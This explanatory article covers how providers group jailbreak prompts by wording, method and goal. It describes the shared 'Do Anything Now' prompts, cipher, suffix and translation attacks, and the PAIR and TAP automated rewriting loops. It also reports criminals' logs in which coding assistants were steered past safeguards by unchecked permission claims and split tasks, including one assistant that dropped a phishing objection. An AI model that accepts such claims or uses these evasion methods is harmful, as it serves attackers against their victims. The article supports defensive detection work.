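# Grouping jailbreak prompts that share no wording: rewritten, encoded, translated and machine-optimised attacks

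## How similar prompts are grouped

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse, such as a request for malicious software or for help with a weapon. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many jailbreaks wrap extra content around a forbidden question, which is how *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a jailbreak. Others reword, encode or translate the question itself.

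Companies that run chatbots (providers) sort flagged prompts into jailbreak families, which are sets of jailbreaks that a provider treats as one because they share a text, a method or a goal. One review and one fix can then cover the whole family. In June 2026, for instance, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained an improved classifier (a model that labels a prompt or an answer, such as harmful or harmless) that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms on routine coding and debugging. A provider can accept more false alarms to block a technique that many people might use, but hardly to block every odd prompt. *Rapid Response* (2024) proposes a general policy of watching for new jailbreaks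 and blocking others of the same kind after seeing a few examples.

A cluster is a group of prompts that an algorithm has put together because they are similar by some measure, and a prompt that isn't grouped with any other is a singleton. Somebody has to review a singleton from scratch, without using what the provider learned from earlier attacks. The provider also can't tell whether it comes from a lone experimenter or is the first of many, and can't combine its evidence with evidence from related prompts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, cluster conversations because signs too weak to act on in one conversation can add up across many. In their system, a prompt that is too far from every existing cluster starts a new one, which at first contains only the evidence from that prompt.

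### Detection and grouping

Detection means deciding whether a given prompt is an attack. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), an Anthropic paper, is about detection. A detector's quality depends on how many attacks it misses and on its false-positive rate, the share of harmless prompts or conversations it wrongly flags. Grouping means deciding which prompts in a set belong together.

A provider can do one of these jobs well and the other badly. A classifier may give two prompts top scores, but the scores don't show whether both prompts use the same trick. A grouping algorithm may place a prompt that no classifier flagged with thirty flagged ones, which is a good reason to read that prompt again. Grouping also doesn't require a notion of harm. Most of its techniques come from work on copied web pages, reprinted newspaper articles and duplicated training data, and can be explained using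 sentences about a bicycle.

### Text, method and goal

In the simplest kind of family, the prompts share a block of text. "Do Anything Now", a jailbreak from the early days of ChatGPT, was a set of instructions that users could add to almost any forbidden question. CNAS calls this kind of jailbreak universal. Copies of "Do Anything Now" look nearly identical even when one user wanted help with hacking and another wanted sexual content.

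Prompts can also share a method, the way they try to get an answer, without sharing any wording. A prompt that casts the model as a ship's cook and one that casts it as a retired judge both use role play. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) sort jailbreaks by method into seven families, including impersonation, persuasion, and encoding and obfuscation. They built the scheme from earlier taxonomies and 1,364 conversations in which 48 students attacked a model trained on Italian and English.

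A jailbreak's goal is what it asks for, and this can vary independently of the method used to disguise the request. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) applied 912 disguise strategies to each of the same 125 harmful requests, producing 114,000 prompts. Grouping these by method gives 912 families of 125 prompts, and grouping them by goal gives 125 families of 912. Both groupings are correct, but no two prompts share a family in both.

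Researchers disagree about whether the field neglects the method of an attack or its goal. Giarrusso and colleagues argue that many deployed safeguards rely on categories of harm and miss how a prompt steers the model. Hossain and colleagues argue that existing taxonomies sort by form or mechanism and leave out what the attacker is after. They can both be right, since the first criticism is about deployed filters and the second is about research. A provider needs to group prompts by method to patch a trick, and by goal to investigate who wants what. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity separates method from goal, defining "breadth" as the number of distinct tasks on which the same technique works.

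### Edit distance and shared word sequences

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Changing "home" to "work" in "Please explain how to fix a flat bicycle tyre at home" gives an edit distance of one if we count words, or three if we count letters. Prompts like these two, which differ by only a few characters or words, are called near-duplicates.

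Edit distance takes too much computation to use on large collections. The time needed to compare two texts grows, at worst, with the square of their length, and a million prompts make about 500 billion pairs. Broder rejected edit distance for very large collections for this reason in *On the resemblance and containment of documents* (1997), when the problem was copied web pages. Edit distance also handles moved text badly. Moving a paragraph from the top of a prompt to the bottom gives as bad a score as deleting it and typing it out again.

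Broder's alternative cuts each text into overlapping sequences of words and compares the two sets of sequences. The bicycle sentence has eleven words and therefore nine three-word sequences, from "Please explain how" to "tyre at home". The Jaccard index, which Broder called resemblance, is the number of sequences that both texts contain divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two taken together:

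J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Changing "home" to "work" replaces one sequence. The two sentences still share eight of their ten distinct sequences, so the index is 0.8. The drop is small because the last word of a sentence appears in only one sequence. A word in the middle appears in three, so changing it lowers the index much more.

| Compared with the original sentence | Words edited | Shared / distinct sequences | Jaccard index |
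|---|---|---|---|
| "home" becomes "work" | 1 | 8 / 10 | 0.8 |
| "fix" becomes "mend" | 1 | 6 / 12 | 0.5 |
| "fix" becomes "mend", "tyre" becomes "wheel" | 2 | 3 / 15 | 0.2 |
| "My bike has a puncture and I need to mend it myself" | 12 | 0 / 19 | 0 |

The length of the sequences also matters. An index of single words doesn't record their order, but with very long sequences one changed word stops many of them from matching, so Broder treats the choice of length as a compromise.

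A few differing words lower the index less in long prompts than in short ones, sometimes too little. Suppose two prompts contain the same 300-word jailbreak text, each followed by a different ten-word question, with no sequence in common between the endings. The prompts share 298 of 318 sequences, giving an index of 0.94. By this measure, they are more similar than two bicycle sentences that differ only in their last word, even if the questions are about unrelated subjects.

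Working out the index for every pair is still too slow for a large collection, and MinHash is the usual shortcut. A hash function gives each sequence a number that looks random but is always the same for that sequence, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each prompt. In the bicycle pair, any of the ten distinct sequences is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two prompts keep the same number only if that sequence is one of the eight they share, so the chance of a match is eight in ten, which equals the Jaccard index. The share of matches across many hash functions is therefore an estimate of the index.

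Stanford NLP's *Near-duplicates and shingling*, a textbook chapter, uses 200 repetitions. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which documents a cleaned collection of Somali web pages, uses 64, giving a standard error of √(J(1 − J)/64), or about 0.06 for a Jaccard index J of 0.5. The stored numbers also let the program skip most comparisons. The Somali project divides them into 16 bands of four and examines only pairs that agree on a whole band. A pair with Jaccard index s passes with probability 1 − (1 − s⁴)¹⁶, which is near certainty at 0.8, a little under two in three at 0.5, and about one in forty at 0.2. Edit distance can be used at the end, when few pairs remain. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) keeps a pair only if its Jaccard index and a similarity score based on edit distance both exceed 0.8.

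These methods work surprisingly well on ordinary chatbot traffic. Much of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, is repetitive. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) counted seven-word sequences in it and found one prompt template in as many as 81,196 conversations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) traces such repeated prompts to automated users, including bots that request images or label data, and detects them by comparing the first 100 characters. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) used MinHash to reduce an earlier release from about 990,000 conversations to 520,000. People who paste a known jailbreak also produce repeated text that these methods can detect.

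### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Comparing word sequences doesn't work for the puncture sentence in the last row of the table. It is the same request as the original but scores 0, the same score an unrelated text such as a bread recipe would get.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point the same way, with 1 for the same direction. The calculation multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of both lists as vectors:

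cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

For the toy embeddings (1, 2) and (2, 1), the products add up to 4, each vector has length √5, and the similarity is 4/5, or 0.8. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. A good embedding model should place the puncture sentence close to the tyre sentence, because both come from someone who wants to repair a flat tyre.

Some evidence that embeddings find matches that word-sequence matching misses comes from outside jailbreak research. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026) describes a search for borrowings from the Latin Bible in Augustine's *De Trinitate*. A standard matcher that looked for 25-word sequences was precise but missed far too many borrowings, since a loose quotation rarely keeps 25 words intact. Tuning it to look for five-word sequences helped considerably, but it still performed well below the embedding models.

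*Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2022) tested ways of grouping duplicates on 27,210 articles from American newspapers. The newspapers had cut the same agency stories differently, and scanning had introduced errors. People had identified by hand which articles came from the same source. True duplicates had an average Jaccard index of only 0.30 on three-word sequences, and 19% of duplicate pairs had no ten-word sequence in common. The scores are on the Adjusted Rand Index, which here is 100 for a perfect match with the hand-made groups and near 0 for chance. The two word-overlap methods scored 73.7 and 75.0. Embeddings scored 91.5, and adding a second model that reads the most similar articles in pairs raised the score to 93.7.

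The result of 91.5 may not carry over to jailbreaks, because nobody had garbled the newspaper articles on purpose and the researchers had trained their embedding model on duplicates of the same kind. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) stresses that what counts as similar depends entirely on a model's training. Embedding models also differ in the languages they support and in how much text they accept before cutting it off. Both limits matter for prompts that are written in rare languages or heavily padded.

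Even in plain English, cosine similarity can miss a small change that matters. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.96 between two versions of a long sentence about research grants, one with "may be available" and the other with "may very well be available". Negating one of the sentences gives 0.98, so reversing the meaning lowers the similarity less than adding "very well" does. A warning against doing something may therefore score as similar to a request for instructions on doing it.

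### From pairs to clusters

Each of these measures scores a pair of prompts. To form clusters, the provider picks a threshold, links every pair that reaches it, and puts prompts in the same cluster if a chain of links connects them. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) does this for web pages in many languages, with a threshold of 0.8. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) did it for 275,635 prompts in which WildChat users asked for stories, linking pairs with a Jaccard index of at least 0.5. This produced 22,999 clusters and 68,271 singletons. The singletons made up about a quarter of the prompts, though they were three quarters of the groups.

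The grouping depends heavily on the threshold. At the 0.9 that Stanford NLP suggests for web pages, the words "home" and "work" are enough to separate the two bicycle sentences. At 0.5, both sentences and the version with "mend" are in the same group. *AutoPYara* (2026) reports the same pattern for malicious software, with lower thresholds merging samples into larger clusters and higher ones splitting them into small groups and singletons.

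Links also chain, so a cluster can contain prompts that would not be linked directly. Changing "fix" to "mend" produces a sentence that scores 0.5 against the original. Also changing "tyre" to "wheel" produces one that scores 0.5 against the "mend" version but only 0.2 against the original. With a threshold of 0.5, all three end up in one cluster. This is useful for a jailbreak that users keep editing, because the cluster includes its successive drafts, but a single false link can also merge two unrelated families.

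Unrelated pairs far outnumber related ones, so even a low error rate can produce many false links. The newspaper test set of Silcock and colleagues has 54,996 duplicate pairs and about 101 million pairs that are not duplicates. A method that wrongly linked one in a thousand of the non-duplicate pairs would create about 101,000 false links, nearly twice the number of true ones. Silcock and colleagues describe community detection as one remedy. It looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them, and researchers have also run it on real jailbreaks.

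A similarity threshold that works for one embedding model or kind of text does not carry over to another. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), which deals with reworded copies of mathematics problems, chose a cosine similarity of 0.75 by testing on held-out examples, balancing the risk of merging distinct problems against the risk of missing copies. Silcock and colleagues used 0.92 to pick the pairs for their second model. Tuning a threshold on held-out examples requires knowing their correct grouping already, and there may be no such examples for a new kind of attack.

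### Precision and recall of a grouping

Precision and recall are the standard measures of those two kinds of mistake. Precision is the share of prompt pairs in the same cluster that belong together. Recall is the share of prompt pairs belonging together that the algorithm put in the same cluster.

Suppose an algorithm sorts six prompts, four about flat tyres and two about baking bread. It puts three tyre prompts and one bread prompt in a cluster and leaves the other two prompts ungrouped. The cluster contains six pairs, three of them correct, so precision is 50%. Seven pairs belong together (six tyre pairs and one bread pair), and the algorithm found three of them, so recall is 43%. If it had put all six prompts in one cluster, recall would have been 100% and precision 47%. If it had left every prompt ungrouped, it would have made no false matches, but recall would have been 0%.

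Counting pairs gives large families a lot of weight, because a family of 100 prompts contains 4,950 pairs and a family of ten contains only 45. A provider can therefore report high recall while missing most of its small families. Precision and recall also mean little without a definition of what the prompts in a family are supposed to share. In the grid of 114,000 prompts from Hossain and colleagues, a perfect grouping by method would score zero on both measures against families defined by goal.

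Precision is also much easier to check than recall. Deshmukh and colleagues had people judge 50 pairs from inside their clusters and 50 pairs with one prompt inside a cluster and one outside it, and the judgments matched the clustering every time. The first 50 pairs are decent evidence of precision, but the other 50 are weak evidence of recall. A random prompt from outside a cluster is nearly always about something else, so those pairs were very unlikely to include a reworded copy that the method had missed.

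### Four ways to change the surface form

Attackers can change a prompt's surface form (its characters and words) without changing its goal. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, British and American government testers, and published research. Nineteen used ciphers, and the rest used techniques such as role play, prompt injection (instructions slipped into the model's input) and suffixes. None needed a language model to write it, so the collection leaves out one of the four types of attack that matter most for grouping.

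In a rewriting attack, an attacker model writes jailbreaks and repeatedly revises them based on the target model's replies. A suffix attack uses automated search to find a string, which often reads as gibberish, and adds it to the end of the request. A cipher attack encodes the request, leaving few or no ordinary words. A translation attack translates the request into a language that was scarce in the target model's training data.

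## Copied jailbreaks and recovered attacker logs

Grouping by wording works best on jailbreaks that people copy from one another. In 2023, users swapped such prompts on Reddit, Discord and websites that collect prompts, and many copies stayed close enough to the original for edit distance to link them. Logs from criminals' computers, published in 2026, contain very different prompts, written for one project at a time, and many read like ordinary security work.

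### Linking shared jailbreaks

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 14 sources, including three Reddit forums, six Discord servers and three websites. They counted 1,405 of these prompts as jailbreaks, mostly based on tags that users had attached. An earlier version, with data ending in May 2023, included 666 jailbreaks.

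The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens (words or parts of words), long enough that small edits would leave most of the text unchanged. The 1,405 prompts make fewer than a million pairs, few enough to compare by edit distance. Shen and colleagues gave every pair a similarity score based on edit distance and linked the pairs that scored above 0.5, which were only 0.457% of the total, or about 4,500.

To keep a single false link from merging two families, Shen and colleagues used community detection, with a method called the Louvain algorithm. It searches for the grouping with the highest modularity, which is the share of links that fall inside groups minus the share that would fall there by chance:

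Q = Σ [L/m − (k/2m)²]

The sum runs over all groups. L is the number of links inside a group, k is the number of link ends attached to its prompts, and m is the number of links in the whole graph. Suppose three prompts about flat tyres all link to one another, three prompts about bread do the same, and one false link joins a tyre prompt to a bread prompt, making seven links in total. Each group has three internal links and seven link ends, so splitting the prompts by subject gives 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²), or about 0.36. Putting all six in one group gives 0. The split scores higher, so the algorithm keeps the two subjects apart despite the false link.

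Louvain starts with each prompt in its own community and moves prompts into neighbouring communities when that raises modularity. It then treats each community as a single point and repeats the process. It found 131 communities among the 1,405 jailbreaks, with a modularity of 0.851. Three other algorithms found 127 to 140 communities with slightly lower modularity, so the choice of algorithm made little difference.

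High modularity doesn't show that the prompts in a community use the same method, but the large communities made sense when Shen and colleagues read them. One contains the original "Do Anything Now" prompt and its close variants. In another, the prompts create two characters, the second contradicting whatever the first says. However, four of the 11 largest communities have "dan", the short name of the "Do Anything Now" character, among their ten most typical keywords. Grouping by edit distance separated prompts that borrow the same character once enough of the surrounding text differed.

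### Copying and the long tail

The large communities grew because people shared prompts. The first prompt in the original "Do Anything Now" community appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later. Prompts appeared on websites an average of 23 days after they appeared on Reddit and Discord. Shen and colleagues suggest that users share and adapt a prompt once it proves effective, while unpopular prompts quickly disappear.

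One jailbreak community began on Discord, where members asked each other to keep its prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. Those prompts took 109 days to reach websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, so a provider that collects jailbreaks from public forums would have learned of them months late.

About nine in ten of the 131 communities had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small communities lasted 42 days and involved two user accounts on two sources, while the larger ones lasted 208 days and involved 24 accounts on seven sources.

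At least 519 of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, nearly two thirds, posted only jailbreaks that fell outside the 11 largest communities. Those communities involved between seven and 40 accounts each, or 284 in total if no account took part in more than one, and fewer if some did. Most people in the collection weren't dedicated jailbreakers, since 632 accounts posted a jailbreak just once.

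This long tail matters because many of the rare prompts worked. Shen and colleagues took five prompts from each of the 11 large communities and 129 random prompts from the others, and tried them with 390 forbidden questions on three versions of GPT-3.5, which was then a standard model in ChatGPT. The questions ranged from malicious software to legal and financial advice, which explains why the model answered about 40% of them without any jailbreak.

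| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | 11 large communities, average | 11 large communities, best prompt | Other communities, average | Other communities, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 100% | 64% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 100% | 61% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% | 16% | 87% |

In March, the average attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that an attack gets answered) was only slightly lower for the rare prompts than for the popular ones. However, 27% of the popular prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time, compared with 12% of the rare ones.

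By November, most of the jailbreaks had stopped working. The model even refused to say what 1 + 1 is when the question came with a blocked jailbreak. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard, and the refusal suggests that it reacted to the jailbreak text rather than the question. If so, the safeguard targeted families that share a text, and it covered the popular families somewhat better than the rare prompts. Average success rates were 10% for the popular families and 16% for the rare prompts. The best prompts in each group were further apart, at 48% and 87%, but that gap exaggerates the difference because the best of 129 prompts will tend to beat the best of 55 by luck alone.

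The safeguard also failed more often when Shen and colleagues reworded the popular prompts, whose average success rate rose from 10% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. Some of these rewordings changed at most a tenth of the words, which would leave a prompt well inside its original family at a threshold of 0.5. Edit distance could therefore have linked some reworded prompts that the safeguard missed to their originals, but it would be much less useful against a thorough rewrite.

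All of these prompts come from places where people share text for others to reuse. A jailbreak that works for only one request, or that its author wants to keep private, is unlikely to appear there. The 131 communities are therefore good evidence that copied jailbreaks can be grouped by wording, but not evidence of what share of all jailbreaks are copies.

### Searching real conversations

Researchers look for private jailbreaks by searching conversations with chatbots. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a tool for this, *JailbreakHunter*, and tried it on WildChat and on LMSYS-Chat-1M, which is also public and holds a million conversations. A researcher first narrows the collection, for instance to conversations that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged. The tool then computes an embedding of each conversation and plots the conversations and 666 known jailbreaks on a map, with similar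 ones close together. For each message, it also shows the cosine similarity to the nearest known jailbreak and highlights any passages the two share.

In one trial, a safety researcher examined 399 flagged English conversations with GPT-4. One area of the map, away from the known jailbreaks, contained 28 conversations, and the classifier had flagged the model's answers in 25 of them. Many of the users' messages started with similar words. They asked for sexual fiction and shared scattered words with the known jailbreaks, but no long passage, and the researcher judged the prompt to be a separate type.

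Another researcher searched WildChat for conversations where the model first refused and later gave a flagged answer. The 503 results included a group of conversations that opened with the same greeting. These again had no long overlap with a known jailbreak, although many keywords matched.

The prompts in both trials did not match the tool's list, but they closely resembled one another. A provider can therefore group copies of a jailbreak it has never seen before by comparing prompts with each other instead of with a list, as long as several users send similar copies. This does not work when an attack produces a new text each time.

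Two trials picked for demonstration are weak evidence, and they don't show how many jailbreaks the researchers missed. The searches also started from classifier flags, some of them on the model's answers, so a jailbreak whose answers looked harmless to the classifier would never have reached the map.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) addresses the related problem of jailbreaks changing over time. It introduces a dataset of ten months of time-stamped interactions, some harmless and some containing jailbreaks, and a detector that is continually retrained on them. People label only the first month, and the detector then trains on its own labels. It performed as well as a detector trained on correct labels for all ten months.

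A second system in the same work looks for new jailbreaks. It separates the reusable part of a prompt, the template, from the harmful request inside it, and tests whether the template can get harmful answers from a model. The test does not depend on wording, so it could detect a template that resembles no earlier one. But it requires a template that can be separated from the request, and there may be none if an attacker has encoded or rewritten the request itself.

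People can also write successful jailbreaks without a template, and prompts they make up themselves leave no copies to trace. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) reports a user study in which 92 people with varied backgrounds tried to write jailbreaks by hand. They often succeeded, whether or not they knew much about language models.

### Prompts on criminals' computers

In August 2026, Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of how criminals use AI. It draws on prompt logs and other files from computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, most of which are assistants that write code and run commands for the user. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had accidentally exposed the files online.

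Cisco Talos found that users usually just said they had permission, often by claiming to own the equipment they wanted to attack. Others described the work as a hacking contest or part of a bug bounty, a programme in which a company pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Some split a project into pieces, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* describes as small enough that no single request looked harmful. Cisco Talos found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks.

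One user was building a system that sent millions of emails to old addresses to find out which still worked. The assistant objected that people who had never signed up would receive messages about "their" account, and called the plan close to phishing. The user said the addresses belonged to former members of the user's own website. The assistant dropped its objection without checking the claim, although other descriptions in the files contradicted it.

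A bicycle's owner and a thief could both write "Please help me open this bicycle lock, I have lost the key", so the wording doesn't show whether the prompt is a jailbreak. Edit distance, shared word sequences and embeddings would all correctly treat the two prompts as identical, because the only difference is whether the writer owns the bicycle.

The logs contain a real example of this problem. One user gave the assistant a file listing which of a company's systems the assistant was allowed to test, which were off limits and how much the company would pay for each kind of flaw. Cisco Talos judged this user to be a legitimate researcher, and the assistant helped document more than 40 findings. Another user also called the work a bug bounty, but asked for critical flaws of every kind at once and requested a backdoor on the target. Cisco Talos says it was difficult to tell whether people in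 this category were working for a client or had invented the story to get past the safeguards.

A cipher or suffix can leave a prompt in a cluster of its own, which lowers recall, whereas a permission claim may be grouped with mostly honest prompts, which lowers precision. If 99 honest testers write a certain sentence for every criminal who does, even a cluster that contains every copy will be 99% honest, and blocking it will mostly affect honest testers.

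Splitting a task makes grouping harder still. One attack toolkit in the study, Hephaestus, divided its operations among more than a dozen AI agents, each with a narrow role, and used 15 playbooks for separate stages. Its instructions tended to use neutral words instead of openly hostile ones. A request to list a company's web addresses and a request to write up results share no wording, even if they serve the same break-in. Each looks more like an honest programmer's request than like the other. Connecting them requires information about the user or the overall goal, and even more information when the requests come from several accounts.

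Many of the prompts were also too short to compare. The email operator sometimes wrote little more than "u do it". In two sessions with a Chinese-speaking operator, the assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions, while the operator mostly supplied goals, login details and occasional hints. Three-word sequences from such messages would match a huge number of harmless conversations.

Wording helps more when an operator saves instructions for reuse. For instance, a Russian-speaking fraudster had stored a statement in the assistant's memory that all targets were approved, so it applied to every later session. If a provider saw the same stored text in many sessions, near-duplicate matching could link them. That would group one operator's sessions, but wouldn't connect them to those of other people making the same claim in their own words.

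### How common the automated attacks are

Neither Shen and colleagues nor Cisco Talos measured what share of real attacks are rewritten by a model, put into a cipher, translated into a rare language or given an optimised suffix. Their evidence suggests that many attackers use none of these methods. The large communities of 2023 relied on role play and invented modes and rules, all in readable text. The security company Bitsight found jailbreaks from 2023 still circulating in 2026, although it expects the next attack to look different from "Do Anything Now".

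The Cisco Talos logs contain several languages, including Turkish, Portuguese and Chinese. These appear to be the operators' usual languages, and all three are common online, so they aren't examples of translating a request into a rare language to get it answered.

The logs probably don't represent all attacks. People who leave their files exposed are probably more careless than average, although Cisco Talos describes some of the users as advanced. Careful attackers may be more likely to use automated methods. An attacker who sends prompts to a model from a separate program might also leave nothing in a coding assistant's log.

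Security professionals routinely attack systems with permission, so a claim of permission is believable when someone asks a coding assistant to test a website. The same claim would be much less believable from someone asking a chatbot for help with a nerve agent. Attackers with that kind of goal may need stronger disguises, and they are largely missing from these logs.

Safeguards affect which attacks people choose. Someone who gets help by claiming to own a server has no reason to learn a cipher. Most of the jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* used ciphers, but they came from testers and researchers who were looking for weaknesses in the safeguards. The difference from the criminals' logs may reflect what each group needed more than what criminals are able to do. If providers start checking claims of permission, some attackers could turn to ciphers or automated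 rewriting. Others may move to another provider's model. After one model refused, a Spanish-speaking operator in the logs switched to an uncensored model, which did the work.

The forum data is also biased. A suffix or cipher text made for a single request is less useful to others than a template, so people have less reason to share it. If they do share it, grouping by edit distance will tend to put it in a tiny community or in none. One would therefore expect automated attacks to be absent from the large communities whether they were rare or common.

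A provider could get a better estimate by having people label the method of each attack in a random sample of its conversations. The sample would have to include conversations that no classifier had flagged, because a count based only on flagged prompts would miss the most effective disguises.

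## Prompts rewritten by an attacker model: PAIR and TAP

When a chatbot refuses a request, a person can reword it and try again. In 2023, researchers automated this by having a second language model reword the request. The attacker model writes new text for each attempt, so the jailbreak that works may match nothing in a provider's records. However, the earlier attempts contain the same underlying request and may be drafts of the same text.

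### How the loops work

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). An attacker model writes a prompt, the target model answers it, and a judge (another language model or a classifier) scores the answer. If the attempt fails, the attacker model receives the prompt, answer and score, notes how to improve the prompt, and writes a new one. The loop stops when the judge reports a success or the attempts run out.

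The attacker model receives the full history each time, but the target model gets each prompt in a new conversation. A provider that checks one conversation at a time will therefore see each prompt without the earlier attempts.

By default, PAIR makes 30 separate runs at each request, with up to three attempts per run, or up to 90 prompts in all. The attacker model's instructions suggest role play, an appeal to logic or an appeal to authority, depending on the run. Chao and colleagues chose many short runs because most successes came on the first or second attempt, and in runs of more than 50 attempts the attacker model tended to get stuck in a loop.

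*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduces Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which adds branching and pruning to PAIR. In each round, the attacker model writes four new versions of every surviving prompt. An evaluator model discards versions that are no longer requests for the original information, and the target model answers the rest. The evaluator scores the answers, and the ten highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round, for up to ten rounds. PAIR corresponds to a single chain of this tree, with one new version per round and no pruning.

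Against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of requests and sent an average of 22.5 prompts per request. Without branching, it succeeded on only 48%, even with 40 repetitions per request. Without the check for off-topic prompts, it succeeded on 72% and sent an average of 55.4 prompts. The target model's provider never sees the prompts this check discards, so it has fewer prompts to group, but each one should still ask for the original information.

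### Success rates

The original results are for models that are now old. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the average number of prompts sent. Chao and colleagues averaged prompt counts over successful attacks only.

| Target model | PAIR (Chao and colleagues) | PAIR (Mehrotra and colleagues) | TAP (Mehrotra and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88%, 10.0 | 94%, 14.7 | 98%, 11.8 |
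| Llama-2-7B | 4%, 56.0 | 0%, 60.0 | 4%, 66.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51%, 33.0 | 56%, 37.7 | 76%, 23.1 |
| GPT-4 | 48%, 23.7 | 60%, 39.6 | 90%, 28.8 |
| Gemini Pro | 73%, 23.5 | 81%, 11.3 | 96%, 12.4 |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 78%, 40.3 | 94%, 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 24%, 55.0 | 60%, 116.2 |

The two sets of PAIR results differ partly because the studies used different requests, attacker models and judges. Chao and colleagues chose a judge that raised few false alarms, but it missed 47% of the jailbreaks in a sample labelled by people. The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) used three scoring methods on the same eight attacks against three models, and the average success rate was 68%, 20% or 27% depending on the method.

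Later studies don't always find that TAP is better. *LJ-Bench* (2026) found PAIR far more effective than TAP on two small open models. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports success rates for TAP of 17% on Claude Sonnet 4 and 36% on GPT-4o, where the original figure was 94%.

Some newer models are still vulnerable to this kind of attack. *ADVERSA* (2026) tested a different attacker model in five conversations each with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, and 4 of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak. Attacker models can also refuse to cooperate, and *ADVERSA* lost three attempts against Gemini this way.

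Filters stop many of these prompts. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, checked both the prompts and the answers for seven target models. With OpenAI's o3 as the filter, 0% to 9% of PAIR prompts and 1% to 2% of TAP prompts passed both checks, depending on the target. But o3 also flagged 14% of harmless prompts on similar topics. Llama Guard, a smaller classifier, flagged only 6% of the harmless prompts but let through 8% to 48% of the PAIR prompts.

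These pass rates probably underestimate how often an attacker would succeed when working directly against a filtered system, because the loop would then also get feedback from the filter. When Mehrotra and colleagues put Llama Guard behind GPT-4 and ran both loops against the combination, TAP still succeeded on 84% of requests and PAIR on 39%.

### What rewriting does to similarity

How similar two of these prompts are depends on whether they come from the same run, from separate runs with the same goal, or from runs with different goals. Suppose an attacker model is rewriting the harmless request about a flat tyre, and its second draft is "You are a retired mechanic teaching an evening class. Please explain how to fix a flat bicycle tyre at home". The table compares this draft with four other prompts by their three-word sequences.

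| Other prompt | Relation to the second draft | Shared / distinct sequences | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a retired mechanic. Please explain how to fix a flat bicycle tyre at home" | First draft in the same run | 12 / 20 | 0.6 |
| "A retired mechanic is teaching an evening class on how to mend a punctured bike wheel. Write the lesson" | Third draft in the same run | 3 / 32 | 0.09 |
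| "As a safety inspector I need the steps for repairing a punctured inner tube" | Separate run, same goal | 0 / 30 | 0 |
| "You are a retired mechanic teaching an evening class. Please explain how to bake rye bread in a gas oven" | Separate run, different goal | 11 / 25 | 0.44 |

**Successive attempts in one run.** An attacker model can edit its last prompt or write a new one from the same idea. Word overlap catches the edits but misses most of the new prompts. At a threshold of 0.5, it groups the first two drafts in the table but leaves out the third, although all three come from the same run. Embeddings should place all three close together, because they all describe a mechanic and a flat tyre. In TAP, the most similar prompts should be the four versions that the attacker model writes from the same history. Branches that split earlier may differ more, because Mehrotra and colleagues deliberately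 let them keep separate histories and pursue different strategies.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how similar successive attempts in a PAIR or TAP run are. Each PAIR run offers at most three prompts to compare, so most of the prompts PAIR sends for a request come from parallel runs. Chao and colleagues needed about 24 prompts for each request that GPT-4 answered, and used all 90 on each request where PAIR failed. A monitor that judges attempts together would have many prompts to examine, provided it can tell that they belong together.

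**Separate runs with the same goal.** Parallel runs share no history, so their prompts should have little wording in common beyond the terms that name the goal and any phrases the attacker model often uses. If the attacker model replaces those terms with synonyms, as in the safety inspector's prompt, the overlap can fall to zero. Embedding similarity should still be fairly high because the subject is the same, though lower than for two drafts of one story.

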